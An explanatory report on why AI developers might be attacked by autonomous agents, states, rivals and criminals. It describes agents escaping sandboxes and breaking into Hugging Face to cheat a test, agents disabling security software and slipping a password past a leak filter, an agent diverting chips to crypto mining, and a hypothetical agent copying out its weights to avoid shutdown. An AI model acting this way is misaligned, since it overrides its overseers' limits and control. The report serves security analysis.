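# AI developers as targets of attacks by autonomous agents

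## What does an AI developer hold that an attacker would want?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the isolated computers they ran on and, with no human directing them to, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and reached production credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a week later, they had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

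An attacker might break into a frontier developer to get its trained models, computing power, unpublished research, the tests it runs on its models, the credentials for its accounts, or control over how its next model turns out. These differ a good deal in how an intruder could take them and in who could use them afterwards.

### Model weights

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, called the weights the crown jewels of an AI company because they are the product of all the data, chips and research that went into the model. A thief would pay to run the model but not to train it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand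 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A thief who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers normally reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

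Unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation is usually called exfiltration, or self-exfiltration when a model copies out its own weights. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, classes the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Its definition of such an incident also covers deliberate, malicious modification of the weights, which may change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

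The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or prevent than stealing a document. But the developer cannot simply keep them offline, because paying customers need the model to respond at all hours.

### Compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Because chips cannot be copied over a network, an intruder who does not physically steal them can only use them in place, by gaining access to the machines or to an account that pays for them.

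Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion.

People already steal compute on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly scans for usable models, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). One group of attackers sent it the full working instructions for an automated attack tool, expecting a live model to follow them for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.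 The model was meant to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Symantec calls this kind of hijacking LLMjacking. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous and avoid the bans a provider would impose on their own accounts.

The tool looked for any carelessly exposed model server, regardless of who owned it, so the case is no evidence of a preference for frontier developers. Unlike such a server, a frontier developer has enough computing capacity to run a great many copies of a large model at once or to train a new one.

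### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models better or more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as a new model design or a better way of cleaning data, improve the main training. Others improve a model after that training, and others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it.

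Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year. If that pace held, a developer one year behind on methods would need roughly three times the compute for the same result, and stealing the newer methods could close that gap at once.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are more valuable than any single model. A stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately but provide only one model, which becomes outdated. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have made any language model they trained much more usable,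 though the theft itself would not have given them a model.

A stolen training recipe is of little use without compute, data and skilled engineers, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Insights can also lose their value within weeks if other researchers find the same thing. So a rival developer or a state might value an insight more than a set of weights, while a criminal group would probably value the weights more.

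Insights are much harder to contain than weights. They are in code on researchers' computers, in design documents and chat channels, and in people's heads. Some of the most important are very short, and experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Such a leak involves no terabyte-sized transfer that someone could notice. A thief who gets the weights can also work out from them some of the methods used to make the model.

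### Tests, keys and the next model

Developers test their models during training and before release. Their evaluation material consists of the tests, the answer keys and the grading code. A criminal looking for something to sell would probably ignore this material, but it is valuable to an AI model under test because it determines the model's score.

Reward hacking explains why. Much of modern training works by scoring a model's behaviour and strengthening whatever scored well, and models sometimes find ways to score well that the people who set the task did not intend. OpenAI illustrates this with an old boat-racing game, in which a program learned to circle round collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. More capable models find more elaborate methods. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the July break-in that its models had inferred that Hugging Face might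 host solutions to their test, and went looking for secret information with which to cheat. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, more than at stealing answers. In both accounts, the models were after evaluation material rather than weights or money.

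Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens by which a person or program proves its right to use a system. They are valuable mainly for the access they give to everything else. In one case, a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights or breached the core networks, but the contractors could use a frontier model until an outsider tipped off Anthropic and the company shut off access within 90 minutes. A developer can cancel a stolen key in this way, but not a stolen model.

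The remaining asset, which few other companies have, is influence over the next model. An attacker can gain it without stealing anything, by altering the training data or the code that does the training. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight pathways by which a misbehaving model could do serious damage. One is poisoning the training data of future models, and another is planting hidden weaknesses in code that future misbehaving models could use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave each of these a section in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's prospectus also tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code, and that misaligned behaviour could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The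 list of pathways covers what could go wrong, and companies have legal reasons to be thorough in a prospectus, so neither is evidence that a model has tried this.

### What an agent is

An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line, a browser or company accounts. The model itself only produces text. Software around it runs some of that text as commands and returns the results, and the model then produces the next step. This loop can go on for minutes or days.

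Ordinary malicious software follows instructions that its author fixed in advance. The Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, spread to thousands of computers this way, but it failed on machines that its instructions did not suit. An agent that fails at first can read the error message, look up the software and try something else.

The worm ran on the processor of whatever machine it had infected. An agent that runs on a frontier model is more flexible, but it stops when its model stops, and the model needs expensive specialised chips. The agent must therefore have such chips or an account with somebody who owns them, so compute and API keys may be worth more to it than to any earlier kind of malware.

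Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and restrict what code it can run. OpenAI also turns off internet access for some tasks. The July agents escaped from sandboxes of this kind.

Agents can do harm through misuse or misalignment. A misused agent does harm because a person or organisation directs it to, as the operators of the LLMjacking tool intended. Anthropic (2026) described further cases in a September threat report. Between December 2025 and August 2026, people used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in cyber operations, though the company found no malicious activity on its more heavily safeguarded Fable and Mythos models. A misaligned agent acts against what its developer or user intended, without anyone directing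 it to. The July agents count as misaligned because nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, although OpenAI had set them hacking exercises.

When a misused agent attacks an AI developer, the target usually reflects what the agent's operator wants. The choice of target can be evidence about agents themselves only if nobody made that choice for the agent.

Agents also differ in how much access they start with. An agent that a developer uses to write code or run experiments already has an account, and its work requires it to read material that an outside attacker would have to break in and steal. Security specialists call the danger from such trusted access insider risk, whether the insider causes harm deliberately or by mistake. This risk can extend beyond the company that made the model. Another of the eight pathways that METR lists is sabotage of research inside other well-resourced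 AI developers. The July agents had some authorised access at OpenAI and went far beyond it, while at Hugging Face they were outside intruders.

### The claim in four parts

People who call AI developers priority targets for autonomous agents are making four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **The assets are unusually valuable to agents.** Banks and hospitals also hold things worth stealing. The claim requires that an agent, or whoever directs it, gains something from an AI developer that it could not get as easily elsewhere. Value here depends on the goal: an agent trying to pass a test has a use for grading code, and none for a rival's training recipe.
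2. **Agents choose these targets.** An agent may end up inside a developer because that is where it happened to be running, or because a scan turned up an open server. Neither is a choice of AI developers as such.
3. **Agents are able to reach them.** For an outsider this is a matter of hacking skill against a defended network. For an agent already at work inside the company, much of the distance is gone before it starts.
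4. **Defences fall short.** They can only fall short of something, and a company that keeps out ordinary criminals may still be open to a state's intelligence service, which is why RAND grades defences by the attacker they are meant to withstand.

The second claim matters most for deciding what to do. If agents can get in and the defences are weak, but agents don't prefer AI developers as targets, these companies have the same problem as any other firm with poor security, and the same remedies apply. If agents do seek them out, AI developers need better security than other firms.

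## Why would an agent that nobody directed attack another developer?

Researchers have suggested five reasons an agent might attack an AI developer on its own initiative: to finish a task it cannot finish with its current access, to get more compute, to gain abilities from another model, to influence the next model, or to weaken a rival AI. Agents have broken into systems to finish tasks, and there are two reports of agents taking compute for purposes nobody had approved. Researchers support the other three reasons with argument rather than reported incidents.

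"Motive" is used loosely here to mean the result that an agent's actions work towards, as far as people can judge from those actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating outside human control, calls such systems "threat actors" but states that the term is used for convenience and does not imply human-like intentions.

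### Finishing a task

Developers reward agents for completing tasks, so training favours agents that keep going when something fails. An agent may need a file on a system it has no permission to use. If it knows enough about hacking and treats the refusal of access as one more error to get past, it may break in to finish its task. It could do this without any hidden ambition or particular interest in AI companies.

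Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments in which some agents got around security controls that blocked their work. Irregular, a security lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, built a computer network for an invented company called MegaCorp and gave agents three routine jobs: finding information in the company's internal wiki, saving files to a backup server, and turning internal documents into social media posts. The agents ran on ordinary commercial models, and their instructions never mentioned hacking, but some attacked the company's systems anyway. One gained administrator access to the wiki and read a restricted report, and another switched off the security software that had blocked a download. Two agents working together on a post got a password past a filter meant to stop leaks.

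Nobody told the agents to attack, but the set-up encouraged it. The wiki search instructions told the lead agent not to take no for an answer, and the backup server instructions told the agent not to accept errors for any reason. Companies often write instructions like these because they help agents finish their work. In the backup server and social media experiments, the request also came from a user with bad intentions. Irregular adds that the backup agent was likely to refuse to continue once security software had blocked the download, and persisted only in some runs. The experiments show that ordinary models can behave this way under common instructions, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in real companies.

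Real incidents follow a similar pattern. In dozens of AI breaches, agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Impossible tasks seem especially risky. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes highly persistent agents that, when given such tasks, looked for ways to cheat, which could include getting unauthorised access to the internet. METR found that many of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test.

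Whether this motive leads an agent to attack an AI developer depends on its task. In Irregular's experiments, the agents attacked only systems belonging to the company they worked for. An agent preparing a tax return has no use for a frontier developer's servers, but one taking a hacking test or doing machine-learning research may well need something that an AI company holds, such as a model, a dataset or grading code. AI developers give their agents a lot of this kind of work, so AI companies probably face more of these attacks than a bank would.

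The risk of discovery does little to weaken this motive, because an agent that only has to finish its task may lose nothing if somebody finds the break-in a week later.

### Getting more compute

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, more money, and more time before somebody switches the system off. Safety researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because they serve some further goal, and convergent because agents with very different further goals would all have reason to pursue them. An agent with a goal so large that its current compute limits its progress would therefore have a reason to take more. This would be a reason to attack an AI developer only if developers were also the best place to get compute.

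The best-documented case is ROME, a model that an Alibaba-backed team trained to do programming and other computer tasks. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged network traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the model, the team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted training chips to mining, without being prompted to do either.

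Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with old warnings about convergent instrumental goals. The case fits them only in part, because ROME used chips it already had to produce money rather than acquiring more compute. It isn't clear why ROME mined. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a higher score in training, but *Let It Flow* says the tasks did not require it. In any case, the chips belonged to ROME's own developer, and the agent was already running on that developer's systems.

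An agent at an unnamed California company went after compute more directly. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, investigated the case in 2025 and says the agent attacked other parts of the company's network to seize their computing resources, until a business-critical system collapsed. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reported Lahav's account, which gives few details that others can check. If the account is accurate, the agent took compute from the nearest machines, which again belonged to the organisation it was working for.

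Bollinger and colleagues take the idea further in a hypothetical scenario about a power-seeking agent that works inside a frontier developer. After a routine change to its training, the agent begins acting to preserve itself. An upcoming evaluation may lead the developer to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, it obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate and copies its weights to outside cloud machines. By the time researchers notice the unusual compute use and try to isolate the agent, several copies are running elsewhere and paying for more compute with rewards they earn by reporting software flaws.

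In this scenario the main victim is the developer that built the agent, followed by cloud providers, whose machines the agent uses without their full knowledge. Bollinger and colleagues write that the agent takes resources wherever it finds an opportunity and that its victims are "incidental to the goal". So even a fully power-seeking agent need not prefer AI developers as targets, and it may never attack any developer other than its own.

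The scenario dates from June 2026, when Bollinger and colleagues judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities it requires. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into another company, though to pass a test rather than to build up resources. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already concluded that agents inside leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make them highly robust.

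Security researchers also discuss a more capable hypothetical attacker, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision while keeping itself supplied with compute and money. It would be at least as capable as ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on one operation. If its operators lost control of it, it would have to find its own chips to run on.

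Even a HACCA could find computing power more easily elsewhere than at a frontier developer. It could rent chips from a cloud provider or from a smaller marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency. It could also steal cloud credentials, as criminals already commonly do to mine cryptocurrency. Universities and national laboratories have a lot of computing power and often weaker security than commercial providers. All of these sources have obstacles. For example, agents tested in 2025 struggled with cloud providers' identity checks, and a sudden jump in an account's usage can set off an alarm. A stolen account at a frontier developer might give access to an enormous amount of compute, but the developer could likewise cancel it within hours.

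The less compute an agent needs, the more the availability of easier sources weakens its motive to attack a developer. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta has published for anyone to download, takes up about 812 gigabytes. An H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model in its original form needs at least 11 of them. An agent could rent or steal that many without targeting a frontier developer.

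Training a frontier model takes far more computing power. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 246 million hours of H100 time. One of the cryptocurrency marketplaces has advertised hundreds of H100s, but the same training would take about 56 years on 500 of them. Only an agent that wanted to train at this scale would have a strong reason to prefer the largest developers and cloud companies as targets, and it would have to use their chips for months without anyone noticing.

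### Gaining abilities from another model

An agent might attack a developer to gain use of a model that can do things its own model cannot. This is worthwhile only if the other model is clearly better at something the agent needs, the agent has no easier way to improve, and the other model will follow the agent's instructions. If the agent steals the weights, it also needs somewhere to run them.

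An agent has many easier ways to improve than attacking another developer. It can use better tools, apply more compute to reasoning before each step, or divide work among more copies of itself. In some tests of hacking skill, older models with better software around them have beaten newer ones. But these methods mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and extra copies help little with work that must be done one step at a time. Further training can add new abilities, but even for a medium-sized model it may take thousands of chip-hours, as well as suitable data. An agent that is far behind another developer's model might therefore still try to obtain it.

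It would not have to steal that model, though. Bollinger and colleagues point out that models increasingly perform better when they reason for longer as they answer, and that an agent could get this improvement by paying for access to commercial models. It would then not need stolen weights or chips for training, and providers currently sell such access to customers who use pseudonyms. This seems to be the strongest objection to weight theft as a motive, since an ordinary account would do for most purposes.

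An agent that uses a model through an account remains under the provider's supervision. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to such providers the most reliable place to detect an agent that has escaped control. A stolen copy of the model avoids that supervision, but the agent has to move a very large file out of the developer's network and find enough specialised chips to run it. The attempt would also risk exposing the agent when it had most to lose. Theft makes sense mainly for an agent that expects to lose its rented access and already has hardware.

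A stolen model also comes with whatever goals and habits its developer trained into it. It might refuse the agent's requests, do the work badly, or pursue something else. The agent could try to retrain it, but nobody yet knows how to reliably give a model the intended goals. This matters less for a narrow job, such as checking code for errors, where the agent can test the answer. It would be much riskier for the agent to let the model make decisions, because the model may not share its goals.

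### Influencing the next model

Suppose an agent has a goal that will outlast its current task, and a more capable model is likely to replace it. The goal would be more likely to be achieved if the new model shared it. The agent could try to train a successor itself or to influence a model that a company is already training.

With current training methods, an agent could hardly build a better successor from its own resources. Estimates from early 2026 put the cost of training a leading model at between $100 million and $1 billion. An agent that was very good at stealing might be able to get that much, as North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. But it would then have to use the money to get a large amount of compute, and cloud companies that sign long contracts for chips want an established business, a credit record and compliance with export rules. The agent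 would also need training data and advanced engineering skill, and the successor might not share its goals.

Breaking into a company's existing training process might be more practical, because the company would supply the chips, the data and the engineers. To succeed, the agent would need roughly the skill that leading state hacking groups bring to their standard operations. RAND rates those operations, which have up to 100 people and $10 million each, at OC4 on a scale of operational capacity that runs from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the strongest states. A matching scale of security levels runs from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL4 can probably withstand most OC4 operations, so the target would have to be below SL4. A HACCA that only just met the definition would be at OC3, the level of an organised criminal group.

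RAND drew up its security levels for the protection of weights, so they are only a rough guide here. Someone who wants to influence training has to change data or code, which may be easier to reach than the weights. The argument also assumes several things that have nothing to do with breaking in:

1. The agent's goal extends beyond its own task, and the agent acts to pass it on to a different model. An agent that is only trying to pass today's test has no use for a successor.
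2. The agent can tell which changes would give the new model that goal. Developers find this hard even with full control of the training.
3. The changes survive the rest of the training and the tests before release. If somebody finds them, the company can discard the affected model and start again from an earlier version.
4. Another developer is a better place to try this than the agent's own.

The last assumption looks the weakest. Many agents already write code and run experiments at the company that built them, and someone there is probably training the next version. Another developer would be a better target only if it were well ahead or much easier to enter. The agent would also have to break in from outside and stay unnoticed until the training finished.

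The value of such an attack also depends on whether developers stay ahead of rogue agents. Developers can use any low-compute method of improvement that a rogue deployment can use, and they have far more compute. As long as they keep advancing, they will have the most capable new models, and an agent that wanted to influence the future would have reason to target them. If developers paused, rogue agents outside the companies might catch up using methods that need less compute, and so have less need to attack them. A pause would probably also bring closer attention to rogue agents, so its overall effect on the danger is unclear.

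### Weakening a rival or a defender

As companies deploy more agents, an escaped agent might have to compete with other systems for compute and money, or avoid AI systems that defenders use to find it. It might attack the developer of such a system to learn the system's weaknesses or disable it. The agent would first need to recognise the system as a threat, and the attack would have to harm that system more than it harmed the agent's chances of staying hidden.

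The closest experimental example of this is the agent at MegaCorp that switched off the security software on its own server because the software was blocking a download. The agent did not attack the company that made the software, and doing so would not have helped it finish the download.

There is also some evidence against a general rivalry between AI systems. Bollinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models moved other models' weights to a different server to save them from deletion. The agents in the July attack shared information and divided up work, according to METR. However, they all came from the same developer and many were trying to deceive the same scorer, so agents with conflicting goals might behave differently.

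An agent that wanted to avoid a defensive AI would usually do better not to attack the AI's developer. Being discovered is a bigger risk for an agent with this motive than for one with any of the others, because the developer has security staff and strong models of its own, and a failed attack would alert the developer to the agent. Even a successful attack might not achieve much, because the developer's customers could switch to another company's system.

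## What would states, criminals and rivals gain by sending agents against a developer?

States would gain most from using a stolen model privately and from research that helps their own companies catch up. Rival developers want a model's abilities, which they have mostly got by copying its answers through the public service. Criminals mainly want to use models at someone else's expense, which they do by stealing customers' keys. People planned and ran most of these efforts, but attackers now leave much of the hacking to agents, and one criminal group has used agents against about thirty AI companies.

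### What a stolen model is worth

A thief might hope to run a stolen model and sell access to it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that this would rarely be profitable. A large developer has far more chips and many more customers to spread its costs over, so even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices. A thief with an unreleased model might briefly offer something better than anything on sale, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its own best model and charge less for it.

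The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. They show its architecture (how its parts fit together), but a competitor would also need the training methods to build the next model. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief might get trade secrets out of it by asking. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets as well.

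A stolen model loses its value quickly. Banerjee's rough guess is that another state might pay $100 million or more for one, but probably not if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the best, since the buyer would gain only that much of a lead.

These objections apply to thieves who want to sell something. A state that wants the model for its own use doesn't have to compete on price. It can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development with no developer watching. It also has good reason to keep the theft quiet. A developer could easily recognize its own model if it were offered publicly, for example by having trained it to react to a secret phrase, and a state caught with a stolen American model would damage its relations with other countries.

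Using a stolen model privately would be worth most if the model was unreleased and sped up AI research. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes the company's own research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model and speed up its own research by the same factor, if it had the chips and researchers to use it. It could not get this help by paying for an ordinary account, because the model would not be available to customers.

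### States

A state's intelligence services could use stolen weights without depending on a foreign company that might cut them off. Stolen research, such as a training method that needs half the compute, would help the state's developers build their own models, especially where chips are scarce. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A chip shortage would also make it harder to run a stolen model for large numbers of users.

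States are less likely to target computing power, because they can buy or build data centres openly, within the limits of export rules.

A state could also gain from sabotaging a rival country's leading developer, because slowing it down would help even if the attackers stole nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. Their top priority was a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to developers. The ranking reflects experts' concerns and isn't evidence that states have carried out such attacks.

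### Employees acting for others

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of a developer's secrets without needing to hack anything. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

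While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding another. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's technology. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft counts but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and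 feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. The judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction.

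So the case is good evidence that a developer's knowledge is worth stealing, but it does little to show that a state arranged the theft. Ding took instructions for getting more out of chips, not model weights or the chips themselves. An employee in the same position today could have an agent search and sort the documents, which would save time but would not give the employee access to any new files.

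### Competitors

A competitor can get much of what it wants from a rival's model without breaking in. It can use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a company secretly collects answers from a rival's model on a huge scale, usually through fake accounts, and trains on them without permission.

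OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

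By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
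| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, worked through resellers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent Anthropic surveillance footage of a person it was tracking.

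Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which showed Chinese organisations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

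In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee had advanced a bill the day before that would authorise sanctions on the companies responsible.

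Kratsios wrote that companies that distill American models cannot reproduce their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But they can sell products that seem to perform about as well on some tests at a fraction of the cost, as ASIS International reported from the same memo. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring large gains in coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also found that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student, so distillation offers some of the unrestricted use that makes stolen weights attractive.

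Some competitors also wanted Claude as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study new model designs. The competitors did all of this through models that Anthropic offers to the public. Staff at the Chinese companies planned the copying and chose which models to copy. Claude wrote SenseTime's distillation software and monitored training runs, but it did so on behalf of the company's staff.

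Distillation is cheaper and less risky than a break-in, so it probably reduces the demand for stolen weights. But if copying through the public service stops working, a competitor that is falling behind has more reason to steal weights or research. Anthropic reports that its safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to copy the Fable model's hacking skills and turn to models Zhipu thought had weaker safeguards. By November, blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with chip restrictions, were delaying Chinese releases such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

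### Criminal groups

Most criminals would struggle to make money from weights. They would need either many specialised chips to run a frontier model or a buyer willing to deal with them. They could, however, threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, much as they already do with stolen customer records. A working key to somebody else's account is easier to steal, and they could use it immediately.

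A stolen key gives criminals free computing and a way to hide, as LLMjacking (the hijacking of other people's AI models) does, and they can also resell it. According to Anthropic, several criminal groups now seek only access to AI, which they sell through brokers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins.

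People linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, found AI keys on systems they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A lone French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Agents did much of the work in both cases. The keys came from Anthropic's customers, and neither attacker got into the company's own systems.

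The LLMjacking tool that Symantec caught with its decoy also relied on an agent. According to Markovic, the tool looked for open model servers, hastily built test systems, and company gateways to paid AI accounts. The decoy also received a cryptocurrency-mining script that seemed to be written for camera servers.

### How much of the work agents do

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the first known large case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on hacking rather than decisions about whom to attack and how far to go. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare a way in, and a person then spent two to ten minutes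 reviewing and approving the attack.

People chose the roughly 30 targets and decided which data to take and whether the agents could use stolen passwords to go further into a network. The group got into only a handful of the targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. The length and intensity of the activity eventually exposed the group.

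Anthropic lists the early targets as major technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and names no AI company. One of the technology corporations may have been an AI developer, but the case is evidence of what agents can do for a state rather than evidence that the state was interested in AI developers.

Later espionage cases also show little sign of interest in AI developers. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence using agents against more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, defence bodies and drone makers. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 more, in fields from education and retail to energy and government. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only attacks that use its own models, so the cases can't show how often spies target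 AI developers overall.

A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 set out to attack AI companies. It had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and in one of those attacks it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The group then compromised an AI supplier's automated testing system and obtained the supplier's keys for several AI providers. Its agents switched to those keys and continued their attacks on the supplier and on unrelated targets.

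In a follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated aim was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. People set the targets, and agents, some without human supervision, searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them.

This is the clearest public case of attackers sending agents against AI companies because of what those companies have. The group wanted to use the kind of model that Banerjee considers most worth stealing, rather than copy its weights. Anthropic, the campaign's final target, is also the only source of information about it.

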